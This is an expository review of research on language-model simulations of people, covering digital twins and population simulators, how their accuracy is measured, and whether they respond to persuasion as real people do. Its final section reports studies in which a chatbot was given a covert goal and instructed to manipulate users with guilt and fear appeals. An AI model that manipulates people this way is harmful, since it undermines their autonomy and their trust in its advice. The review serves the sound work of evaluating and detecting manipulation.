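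The largest collections resemble an artificial census. *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses survey data to construct 500 million synthetic households, each described by 36 fields such as income, debt and family structure, and adjusts the collection to match selected population totals. A separately trained model chooses among each household's options, and an accounting program calculates the effect on its cash and debts.

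In one run, 12 million of these households decided whether to postpone a purchase or borrow for it under two sets of conditions, one with higher purchase goals and credit limits than the other. The same design could test a sales pitch, since it shows how each household responds with and without the change. But the households are invented, and matching population totals does not ensure that any one of them would respond realistically.

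### Training on the distribution itself

A simulator can also predict a group's answers directly, without simulating its members. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models on about 70,000 pairs, each made up of a group and the distribution of its answers to a question. One question asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. Given the question and a group, such as people living in the American South, the model assigns a probability to each answer from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and to a refusal to answer.

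Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution $p$ and the predicted one $\hat p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{\hat p_k}$$

The sum runs over the answer options $k$. It is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose, so it penalizes predicting only the most popular answer. The method needs only the totals for each group, not each person's answers.

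*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) applies a similar idea to about 40 European countries. The training data contain more than 12 million published group results. The simulator takes a group, a question and a reference distribution, usually the national result, and predicts how far the group departs from that reference.

In an invented example, the question is whether people would consider buying illness insurance online, and the group is women aged 30 to 44.

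| Answer | National result (input) | Prediction for the group (output) | Real result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| Perhaps | 30% | 32% | 36% |
| No | 50% | 42% | 40% |

Imam measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each option. Here the prediction is off by 4 percentage points, while the national result would have been off by 10.

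On an unfamiliar survey, an "evidence gate" determines whether to use the prediction or fall back on the reference. Imam sets the gate's threshold using questions from that survey with known results. In a test with an earlier model, the gate rejected 98% of the predictions for a transit operator's survey, where the model did worse than the reference.

Imam also applied the simulator to a planned metro closure. A standard formula relating travel time to demand implied that 9.3% of affected riders would change their behaviour. When given that estimate as a reference, the simulator predicted 11.8%, with more change among riders under 40. Without a reference, it predicted 45%, and its answers barely changed with the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody can check these figures.

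That dependence on a reference would be a serious problem in judging a new sales tactic, for which no standard formula exists. The training data also consist mostly of survey answers rather than reactions to events. Outsiders cannot reproduce the work because Imam, who founded the company developing the simulator commercially, has not released the model or named the data sources.

### Combining twins and dividing populations

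The main kinds of human model compare as follows.

| Human model | Data needed | Output | What counts as success | Can one point to a real person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or survey twin | One person's transcript, answers or both | That person's predicted answer | Agreement with the person's own answers, relative to test-retest agreement | Yes |
| Message-based twin | Years of one person's messages | A reply in that person's voice | Friends mistake the reply for the real one | Yes |
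| Silicon sample | Demographic details or their distribution | One answer per persona | Group patterns match a real survey | At most, to someone with the same demographics |
| Survey-calibrated collection | Survey data and population totals | One choice per invented household | Totals and choices match survey records | No |
| Distribution-trained simulator | Published group results | Shares of each answer | Small distance from the real shares | No |

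A panel of twins can serve as a population simulator. A tester can put the same question to every twin and count the answers, giving extra weight to groups underrepresented in the panel. But Park and colleagues warn that twins can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the population. If 100 people each have a 70% chance of buying a policy, the best single guess for each is that they will buy, so a panel of twins making best guesses would predict 100 sales instead of about 70.

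Builders can try to train a model to simulate both individuals and groups accurately. The method in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) rewards a model for predicting each respondent's answer and for matching the distribution of answers in groups such as Republicans.

Nobody can turn a population simulator into a panel of twins, because group statistics do not determine who gave which answer. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they trained Chiron, a model meant to predict both individuals and populations. Individual answers from published experiments were rarely available, so they created virtual respondents to match the published averages and spreads.

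Many groups of people can produce the same published figures. Answers of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.26, and so do answers of 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The published figures cannot show whether anyone answered 1, or who did. To predict a particular person, Chiron needs some of that person's answers or writing.

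## How well each kind predicts people's answers

In the best-known result about individual twins, which Park and colleagues reported in November 2024, interview twins running on GPT-4o predicted people's answers to questions from the GSS with a normalised accuracy of 85%. This is the share of a person's answers that the twin predicts correctly, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again two weeks later. A model can get most of that score without any information about the person, so 85% doesn't mean that the twin is 85% of the way to a perfect copy.

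### What normalised accuracy measures

This is easier to see in the results for the rebuilt twins, which run on Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns of the table follow from the first.

| Method | GSS answers predicted | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
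| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3% of the time. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so this guess has a normalised accuracy of 59.3/79.5, or about 75%. The 85% reported in 2024 is therefore about two-fifths of the way from this baseline to 100%. Demographics improve on the baseline by only about one point, while an interview or a survey improves on it by ten.

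Several versions of these figures exist. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes a normalised accuracy of 83% for interviews and 86% for interviews with surveys, from a version of the paper dated April 2026. The figures in the table are newer, since the revised paper cites work from October 2026.

Test-retest agreement is a benchmark that a twin can exceed. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of answering yes to a question each time she is asked. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), but a twin that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118%. So the fine-tuned model's normalised accuracy of 95% doesn't mean that only 5% of the predictable differences between people remain to be found.

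Predictions remain nearly as accurate when much of an interview is removed. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with bullet points, which kept the facts but not the person's way of talking, gave an accuracy of 68.7%. Interviews were better than surveys at predicting answers about work, religion, class and well-being, while surveys were better at predicting attitudes. This is presumably why combining the two worked better than using either alone.

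### A test on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Several of them had helped build the Twin-2K-500 dataset, so they were testing their own twins. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each twin was given all of its person's earlier answers and asked the same new questions.

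Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. Near misses get partial credit, so these scores are not comparable with the GSS percentages. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers for each outcome.

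| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full file of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. The difference of 0.002 is well within chance. But the full file did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

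Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins did worse on political questions and on questions with a more socially acceptable answer, which they tended to choose. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A stronger language model probably accounts for little of the difference. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best average correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. The 85% result from 2024 came from GPT-4o, which is older than any of these models. Peng and colleagues did not try Opus 5.5, which might do somewhat better.

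The choice of correlation matters more. Peng and colleagues correlated predicted and actual answers across people for each question, whereas the 2024 study by Park and colleagues correlated them across questions for each person. Suppose the translator and the teacher from the insurance example rate three statements from 1 to 7: that people should keep promises, that they save enough, and that they would buy insurance from a chatbot. The translator answers 7, 4 and 1, and the teacher answers 6, 5 and 3. A generic twin that answered 6, 4 and 2 for both would have a correlation of 1.00 with the translator's answers and 0.98 with the teacher's. But it doesn't distinguish between them, so its correlation across people is zero.

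The personality results of Park and colleagues show the same effect. Simulations built from demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on the five traits, but their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, no better than predicting the sample's average for everyone. Twins built from both interview and survey data did better, with a correlation of 0.86 and an average error of 0.47. When people retook the test themselves, their new scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their original ones and differed from them by 0.30 on average.

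In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation for twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data with six newer models. Correlations across questions within a person were medium to large, but correlations across people on the same question were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance on about half of the tasks.

But neither the model nor the measure can explain Kinzinger and Hartmann's results. They built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, using three open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Like Peng and colleagues, they compared people one question at a time. Their best correlation was still 0.590, and their best accuracy was 78.8%. For one of the models, personal data raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over a prompt with no information about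 the person, compared with 1.4 points in the mega-study.

The most likely reason is how closely the test questions were related to the information in the twin's file. Kinzinger and Hartmann set aside 183 questions at random from the panel and built the twins from the rest. Most questions concerned circumstances such as employment, housing, income and migration, and fewer than 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. A person's job and qualifications reveal a lot about their income. The GSS test has some of the same advantage, because a survey twin predicts GSS answers from other GSS answers. By contrast, Peng and colleagues wrote new studies on subjects that the file often did not cover.

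Zhang and Ma similarly found that twins given only the answers most relevant to the Big Five personality traits predicted personality nearly as well as twins given the full file. In the German data, adding questions helped, but choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random.

A sales pitch would be unfamiliar too, so the mega-study is probably the better guide to a twin of the teacher. It is also easier to check because its data are public. The interviews in Park's study are not, though academic researchers can get the participants' survey answers and the twins' answers. Park and two colleagues had also co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, before they revised their paper.

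### Whether a twin matches its own person

An accuracy score alone can't establish individuation, because people often give typical answers and a generic model predicts those well.

Park and colleagues tested it on 200 participants. They added a generic simulation that received no information about anyone, then counted how often each twin's answers matched its person's and how often they matched the generic simulation's.

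| Simulation | Same answer as its person | Same answer as the generic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 61% | 75% |
| Survey and interview | 73% | 64% |

The demographic simulations' answers were closer to those of a generic simulation than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. The opposite was true of the twins with rich data, although their agreement with the generic simulation was still high. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, since even a perfect twin of an ordinary person would often give ordinary answers.

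A stricter comparison replaces the generic simulation with one based on demographics. Twins built from both interview and survey data matched their person's answers more often than this stereotype's, but only by 3.6 percentage points. Simulations built from the short paragraph that participants had written about themselves matched the stereotype's answers more often than the person's, by 15.6 points.

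On the mega-study's unfamiliar questions, even twins with a full file failed both comparisons. On answer scales running from 0 to 1, their answers differed on average by 0.252 from their own person's, 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information, and 0.132 from those of a demographic simulation. Individuation therefore seems to depend on the question as well as the twin, so demonstrating it on political attitudes does not establish it for purchases.

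Personality questionnaires are another way to check how well a model predicts a person's answers, because a generic guess is wrong for people with unusual scores. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the posts of 125 Facebook users and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each user. GPT-4's openness scores were off by an average of 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample.

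That result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest real openness scores and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. These Facebook users were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rated everyone as open would do well on average. Two small models that were given no posts had an error of only 0.47. Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat, since they add error that always guessing the population's average would avoid.

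There were exceptions, such as GPT-4, which had some success using the posts to predict agreeableness, including among the least agreeable users. All four models in the study are old and three are very small, so current models may extract more from a person's posts. But the reason for looking at unusual people separately holds for any model, and it applies directly to twins of people like the teacher.

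### Accuracy about populations

A population simulator is accurate when its predicted distribution of answers is close to the real one. Imam's European simulator had an average error of 4.5 percentage points, measured by total variation distance, on 278 questions it had not seen. Using the national result as the prediction for every group gave an error of 5.6 points. A simple statistical model that adjusted the national result by each group's usual difference from it had an error of 5.1 points.

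These errors are small mostly because the simulator receives the national result as an input. The simulator's own contribution is about one point. In 84.3% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a group would be above or below the national figure, compared with 76.8% for the statistical model. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did about as well as the simulator on this without special training.

The advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar material. Nearly all the 278 questions came from families of surveys in the training data. On a separate set of new questions, the error was 3.3 points for Opus 5.5 and 4.7 points for Imam's simulator. On newer rounds of mostly familiar surveys, reusing each group's last known gap from the national result was more accurate than using the simulator.

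Predicting the national result itself is harder. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tried this in 2026 with a simulated copy of its own survey panel. It gave each panellist a twin running on Claude Opus 4.6 (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The prompt contained the panellist's demographics, voting record and 71 earlier answers, along with observations about the person written by another model in the role of a social scientist. The twins took three surveys from January to April 2026, one question at a time. Pew scored these individual twins as a population by comparing their totals with the real ones.

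*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports an average error of about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. The error was larger for some groups, such as Republicans, for whom it was 16.1 points according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

The twins' errors came partly from outdated information. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' approval stayed at 46%. The Democrats' twins were within three points of real Democrats in both surveys. Approval among real Republicans fell from 72% to 69%, but their twins' approval was 88% both times. The 71 earlier answers came from a 2025 survey, and the language model's training data may not have been recent enough to make up for their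 age.

The twins also agreed with one another far more than real people do. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, a view that 42% of real adults held. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened in the real surveys. When asked about sleep, 69% of twins reported five or six hours a night, compared with 39% of people, and no twin reported four hours or less or ten hours or more. The total variation distance between the twins' and people's answers to that question was 30 points.

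Population simulators may be able to do better than Pew's 12 points. Pew notes that asking a model directly for a group's overall result tends to be more accurate, but it chose twins because they show who is being misrepresented. Pew's model, Opus 4.6, is also older than the one Park and colleagues used. But the result still matters for anyone planning to estimate a population's answers by combining those of a panel of twins.

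### Why one kind of accuracy does not bring the other

Twins that each make the best guess about one person can add up to the wrong total, and a simulator can get the total right without predicting individuals well. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 users would buy the chatbot's insurance policy. A model that picks 400 buyers at random gets the share of buyers exactly right, but on average it is right about only 520 people ($0.6\times600+0.4\times400$). Predicting that nobody will buy is right about 600 people, but it puts the share of buyers 40 points too low.

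The same conflict arises with answers on a numerical scale. Let $Y$ be a person's answer and $X$ everything in their file. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the expected answer given the file, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, and the variance of people's answers splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

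The second part is the differences between people that the file does not explain. The best guesses leave these differences out, so they vary less than real answers do. Their standard deviation equals that of people's answers multiplied by the correlation between the two, so if the best guesses had a correlation of 0.6, they would have 60% of the human spread. A builder could restore the missing spread by drawing each twin's answer at random from the distribution its file implies, but this would double the average squared error.

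Researchers call this loss of spread "variance compression". In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of simulated answers was 0.70 times the human figure for simulations built from demographics, and 0.87 times for twins built from both interviews and surveys. In the mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Using a newer model does not necessarily reduce the compression. When Park and colleagues gave the models only demographics, GPT-4o showed little compression and Opus 5.5 showed a lot.

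Twins can also overstate how strongly a population's opinions are correlated. The average correlation between pairs of GSS questions was 0.12 in people's answers, 0.21 in those of the twins with rich data and 0.36 in those of the demographic simulations. Even a panel of twins with a normalised accuracy of 92% would therefore exaggerate how well one opinion predicts another.

When a model gains real information about people, it can get better both at predicting individuals and at reproducing the distribution of answers across a population. The fine-tuned model of Park and colleagues predicted individuals best and also came closest to the real spread of answers and the real relations between them. But when Zhang and Ma adjusted their twins' personality answers afterwards to follow the human distribution, the answers correlated less with those of the people the twins represented, for every model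 and every kind of input.

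## Whether simulated people respond to influence as real people do

A twin could fill in a questionnaire just as the teacher would and still be useless for judging the insurance chatbot, because that judgment depends on how much a frightening sentence changes his response. The change is the difference between his responses with and without the sentence, and a human model can predict both with small errors but still have a large error in the difference. Suppose 12% of real users buy the policy after the sales pitch and 10% after a neutral conversation. A model that predicts 15% and 8% is within three percentage points each time, but it estimates the effect of the pitch as seven points instead of two.

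Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that predict people's answers accurately also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries were assigned to one of 11 appeals about climate change or to a control group. Three small language models predicted each participant's answers from a profile. On a 100-point scale, their average error was about 25 points, close to the 23 points of two regression models fitted to real answers. But their estimates of how much an appeal changed the average answer were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Countries with realistic simulated answers were hardly more likely to have accurate estimates of effects (the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10).

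Selecting for realism could even make estimates of effects worse. Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt produced the most realistic answers from all three models, but worsened their estimates of effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating effects on pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. An evaluator with no experimental results to check against would have chosen that prompt. These models are well behind current ones, so the sizes of the errors may be out of date, but the reason for checking effects separately still applies.

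### A chatbot that moved simulations more than people

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) exposed real and simulated people to the same persuasive chatbots. They recruited 1,200 American adults online and kept 1,129 after removing those who rushed, failed an attention check or left answers out. They simulated each of these people from traits such as education, work, hobbies and stance on climate change. A third group was 1,200 personas with randomly generated traits. None of the simulations used an interview, so they were much less detailed than the twins Park and colleagues built.

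All three groups answered a survey about the environment, either read a fixed message or had a conversation of up to five rounds with a chatbot, and then answered the survey again. One chatbot asked about the user's life and tailored its case to the answers, while another made its case without asking about the user. Both used strategies such as appealing to moral duty or asking people to picture their future selves.

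The table gives the change in each group's average score, on scales from 0 to 1. The figures for policy support and plastic use come from conversations with the chatbot that did not tailor its arguments.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulations of those people | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +0.014 | +0.050 | +0.101 |
| Intention to act | +0.007 | +0.107 | +0.187 |
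| Sustainable consumption | +0.017 | +0.139 | +0.246 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.001 | −0.209 | −0.166 |

Policy support changed about three and a half times as much in the simulations of real people as in the people themselves, and seven times as much in the invented personas. For intentions, the ratios were about 16 and 27. These ratios are rough because the human changes are close to zero. For example, the paper's statistically adjusted scores imply that real people's policy support rose by 0.026 rather than 0.014.

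In the last row, real people gave almost the same answer about their plastic use before and after the chat, as they should have, since a short chat cannot change what someone has already used. The simulations reported using much less afterwards. Doudkin and colleagues suspect a bias towards socially desirable answers. If so, part of the apparent persuasion was probably the language model giving the answer that seemed to fit the conversation.

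The researchers had also used simulations to plan the study. They compared seven strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions, then tried the four most promising ones with real people. Almost nothing worked, except that picturing one's future self slightly raised intentions when the chatbot tailored its case, and the chatbot that did not tailor its case slightly raised sustainable consumption. Relying on the simulations, a company would have expected much larger effects, and a regulator might have banned a chatbot that barely influenced anyone.

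### Effect-size inflation

Simulated people tend to react more strongly than real people do, which researchers call effect-size inflation. Richer data reduce the inflation, but much of it remains. Park and colleagues repeated five published randomized experiments with their participants and with the twins running on Claude Opus 5.5. One tested whether people judge a harm to be greater when they think someone intended it, and another tested how a person's power over others affects trust. Each experiment measured how a change in the situation altered people's responses, though none involved an attempt to persuade.

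The researchers expressed each effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The median ratio of simulated to real effects was 8.2 for simulations built from demographics, 5.8 for those built from a short self-description, 5.5 for survey twins, 5.2 for interview twins and 4.9 for twins built from both surveys and interviews.

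Some of this inflation comes from the narrow spread of simulated answers, because a smaller standard deviation makes $d$ larger. On survey questions, the demographic simulations' answers had 0.70 times the spread of human answers. If the same were true in the experiments, $d$ would be about 1.4 times too large even if the difference between the groups were correct. A factor of nearly six would remain unexplained.

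In one of the five experiments, the effect on real people was so small ($d=0.04$) that it could easily have been chance. The demographic simulations nevertheless produced a statistically significant effect of 0.23, and the survey twins produced one of −0.16. Only the twins with interview data matched the human result. In a test for manipulation, an error like that of the demographic simulations would mean wrongly judging an AI to be manipulative, so this result favours interviews, although it rests on a single experiment.

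Simulations are much better at predicting which effects are larger. Across the five experiments, the effects for twins with both kinds of data had a correlation of 0.92 with the human effects. Five is a small number, but *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a similar result for an archive of 70 survey experiments with more than 105,000 participants. GPT-4 simulated representative samples of Americans, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The correlation also held for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so it was not simply a result of memorization. In a second archive, of 15 very large studies that each compared many treatments, the correlations were lower but similar to those of expert forecasters.

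This is the best evidence for population simulators, because it concerns average effects and doesn't require any simulated person to match a real one. But a correlation does not depend on scale. If a simulator made every effect eight times too large, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large. An evaluator could correct for this if the factor were known and constant, but in the chatbot study it ranged from about 3.5 for policy support to 16 for intentions, even though the people and simulations were the same. A population simulator may therefore be good enough to choose the more persuasive of two sales pitches, but not to decide whether either has an effect large enough to worry about.

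### Excess rationality

The simulations failed in a different way in the economic games. Participants divided money with a stranger, decided how far to trust a partner, contributed to a common fund and chose whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, all with real payments. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and twins with interviews and surveys missed them by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. People who played again two weeks later differed from their own first choices by only 0.21, so individual choices were partly predictable, but two hours of interview did not improve the predictions.

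The twins leaned too far towards whichever choice earned the most money, and by Park and colleagues' measure this bias was as strong with rich data as with demographics. Fine-tuning on other people's choices lowered the average error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone, and its bias reversed, towards contributing too much. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews bring out how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money is at stake. Likewise, a file on the teacher might accurately describe him as careful with money but contain nothing about what he does when he is frightened.

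Giving money to a stranger isn't an error of reasoning, so the games do not prove that a twin would see through a decoy or a fear appeal. But excess rationality would be the biggest problem for definitions of manipulation that refer to bounded rationality, because a test based on such a definition would find no manipulation of a simulated person who always reflects carefully.

Suppose a chatbot's frightening sentence raises the share of already insured people who buy another policy from 5% to 25%, and a week's reflection would bring it back to 5%. A simulator whose users calmly compare policies might predict 6% after the frightening sentence, so the chatbot would be judged not manipulative. A simulator that exaggerates effects might predict 60%. The two errors won't necessarily cancel. The twins running on Opus 5.5 showed both, one in the experiments and the other in the games, and nobody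 knows in advance which would be larger for a new sales tactic.

### Consistency, conformity and resistance

Simulated people also tend to be too consistent. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) gave language models the profiles of 1,571 survey participants in the United States and South Korea. Answering as each participant, the models rated how accurate false claims were, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing the participant would be to share them.

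Among real participants, the correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it ranged from 0.34 to 0.61 across the three surveys. It was consistently higher in the simulations. Both simulated answers also depended too heavily on attitudes and habits, such as trust in science, and very little on whom the person talked to, though the profiles described those contacts. Everything in the profiles together accounted for between 4% and 23% of the variation in real people's answers, much less than in the simulated ones.

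Li and Ji also found that simulated people's actions matched their beliefs too closely. Belief in climate change correlated with pro-environmental action at 0.11 among real people and at 0.39 in simulations run on GPT-4o-mini. A prompt that had the model reason from a person's values to their behaviour raised the correlation to 0.75, even though this prompt gave the most accurate estimates of effects overall. Li and Ji also rewrote some of the appeals to argue the opposite. The model's predictions for belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but those for action followed no clear pattern.

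In the insurance case, people often worry about illness but buy nothing, and a few buy without changing their beliefs. A simulated user who comes to believe that illness is a threat will probably act on that belief. An evaluator who infers purchases from changed beliefs in a simulation would therefore overestimate the harm, and might miss a tactic that gets people to buy without changing their beliefs.

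Few studies check whether a twin revises its answers when the person it models does. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) did so with 341 twins built from demographics and personality scores. Each person had rated a statement about immigration or fuel, seen other people's ratings, and then been able to revise their own. The twins went through the same steps and saw the same ratings.

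Real people moved only somewhat towards the group, with a correlation of about 0.32 between their distance from the group and how they revised their rating. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 language models and averaged 0.47 among the six that did not reason before answering. The models also changed their ratings more than people did, and a twin's change was only weakly related to that of the person it simulated. These results give little support for using twins to identify who was swayed, though these twins were built from little information and ran on open models, some of them very small.

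Simulated users can seem more stubborn than real ones and still resist at the wrong moments. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or clearly endorsed a user's belief. Several language models then wrote the user's next message. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged whether each real or simulated message disputed what the chatbot had said.

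| Who wrote the next message | Disputed a challenge | Disputed an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (195 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Playing the user, GPT-6 Luna pushed back as often when the chatbot agreed with the user as when it disagreed. It seems to have acted as a fact-checker. Whichever side the chatbot had taken, GPT-6 Luna disputed about half of the replies that GPT-6.1 Sol rated wrong and about a fifth of those it rated right. In one conversation, the real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, as seen from outside. The chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the event horizon, and the user repeated the argument. GPT-6 Luna instead explained why the argument was mistaken.

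The size of the gap depends on how one counts messages such as "I meant ...", which GPT-6 Luna often wrote after a challenge. If all of them count as pushback, the model seems to respond to challenges much as real users do. Under either count, it still tends to check facts, which matters for judging manipulation. A simulated teacher who objects only to falsehoods would resist a lie that the real teacher might believe, and would accept the chatbot's sentence about ruined savings because it is true. Huang told the model to use only what the user had shown they knew. This made it less likely to correct the mistakes of the user it was simulating, but it still disputed challenges it considered wrong.

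The table also shows why the overall rate of disputing is a poor test of whether simulated users respond to influence as real people do. Opus 5.5 disputed far more often than real users, yet a challenge raised its rate by 20 points, compared with 12 points for real users. GPT-6 Luna's overall rate was closer to that of real users, but it did not change after a challenge.

### Predicting which message works on whom

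The most encouraging result for individual twins comes from a study of health messages. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, each of whom had rated ten messages about quitting. Each twin received one smoker's profile and seven of that smoker's ratings, then predicted the other three on a five-point scale.

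The best twins predicted a smoker's exact rating 49% of the time for the quality of a message's wording, 45% for whether it would help with cravings and 49% for whether it would help the person quit. Language models without the smoker's earlier ratings were exactly right at most 39% of the time, and statistical models that predicted from traits such as age and nicotine dependence were exactly right at most 38% of the time. When Han and colleagues reduced the scale to negative, neutral and positive, the twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

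Some of the language models without earlier ratings had the smoker's full profile, so most of the improvement must come from the seven ratings. Those ratings may have shown which kinds of message suit a person, or only how high that person's ratings tend to be. A comparison with each smoker's average rating would help separate these explanations. The ratings also record what people thought would help them, and a person can rate a message about quitting highly but keep smoking. Still, a twin that can rank messages for one person is as useful to a manipulator as to a health service.

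So far, detailed personal data have reduced effect-size inflation and improved predictions of how a person rates a message. In the chatbot study, simulations based on real people's traits also inflated effects less than invented personas did on most outcomes. But both findings about inflation concern averages across many people, which a population simulator could in principle predict as well. Predicting whether a particular person would be moved requires a twin, and the evidence on that is one weak correlation from twins built on little personal data and a set of economic games in which richer data did not help.

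### What happened to real people

Nine Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, are a useful standard for any human model because they recorded both what the chatbot did and how people changed. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. They then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they stated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

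The table covers the participants who started out on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards. It shows how many crossed over.

| Subject | Information cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, instructing the chatbot to manipulate made manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, much more common but did not significantly change how many people switched sides. In the health conversations, the instruction clearly did affect how many switched. Across the three subjects, the manipulative version changed beliefs significantly more than the other chatbot in three of six comparisons, and changed behaviour more in none of six. A simulator that treated every manipulative sentence as effective would get most of these results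 wrong.

People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting. Still, a human model can be tested on whether it reproduces these patterns, and one that simply assumed that appeals to fear persuade people would fail.

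The chatbot used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users when instructed to manipulate them, and in 22.3% when given only the covert goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. The simulated users' prompts set how much they knew and how readily they gave way. The rates may differ because simulated users converse differently, but also because the researchers could prompt the chatbot more aggressively when no real person would read its replies. Even so, an error in the human model can change how the system under test behaves, as well as whether the user is influenced.

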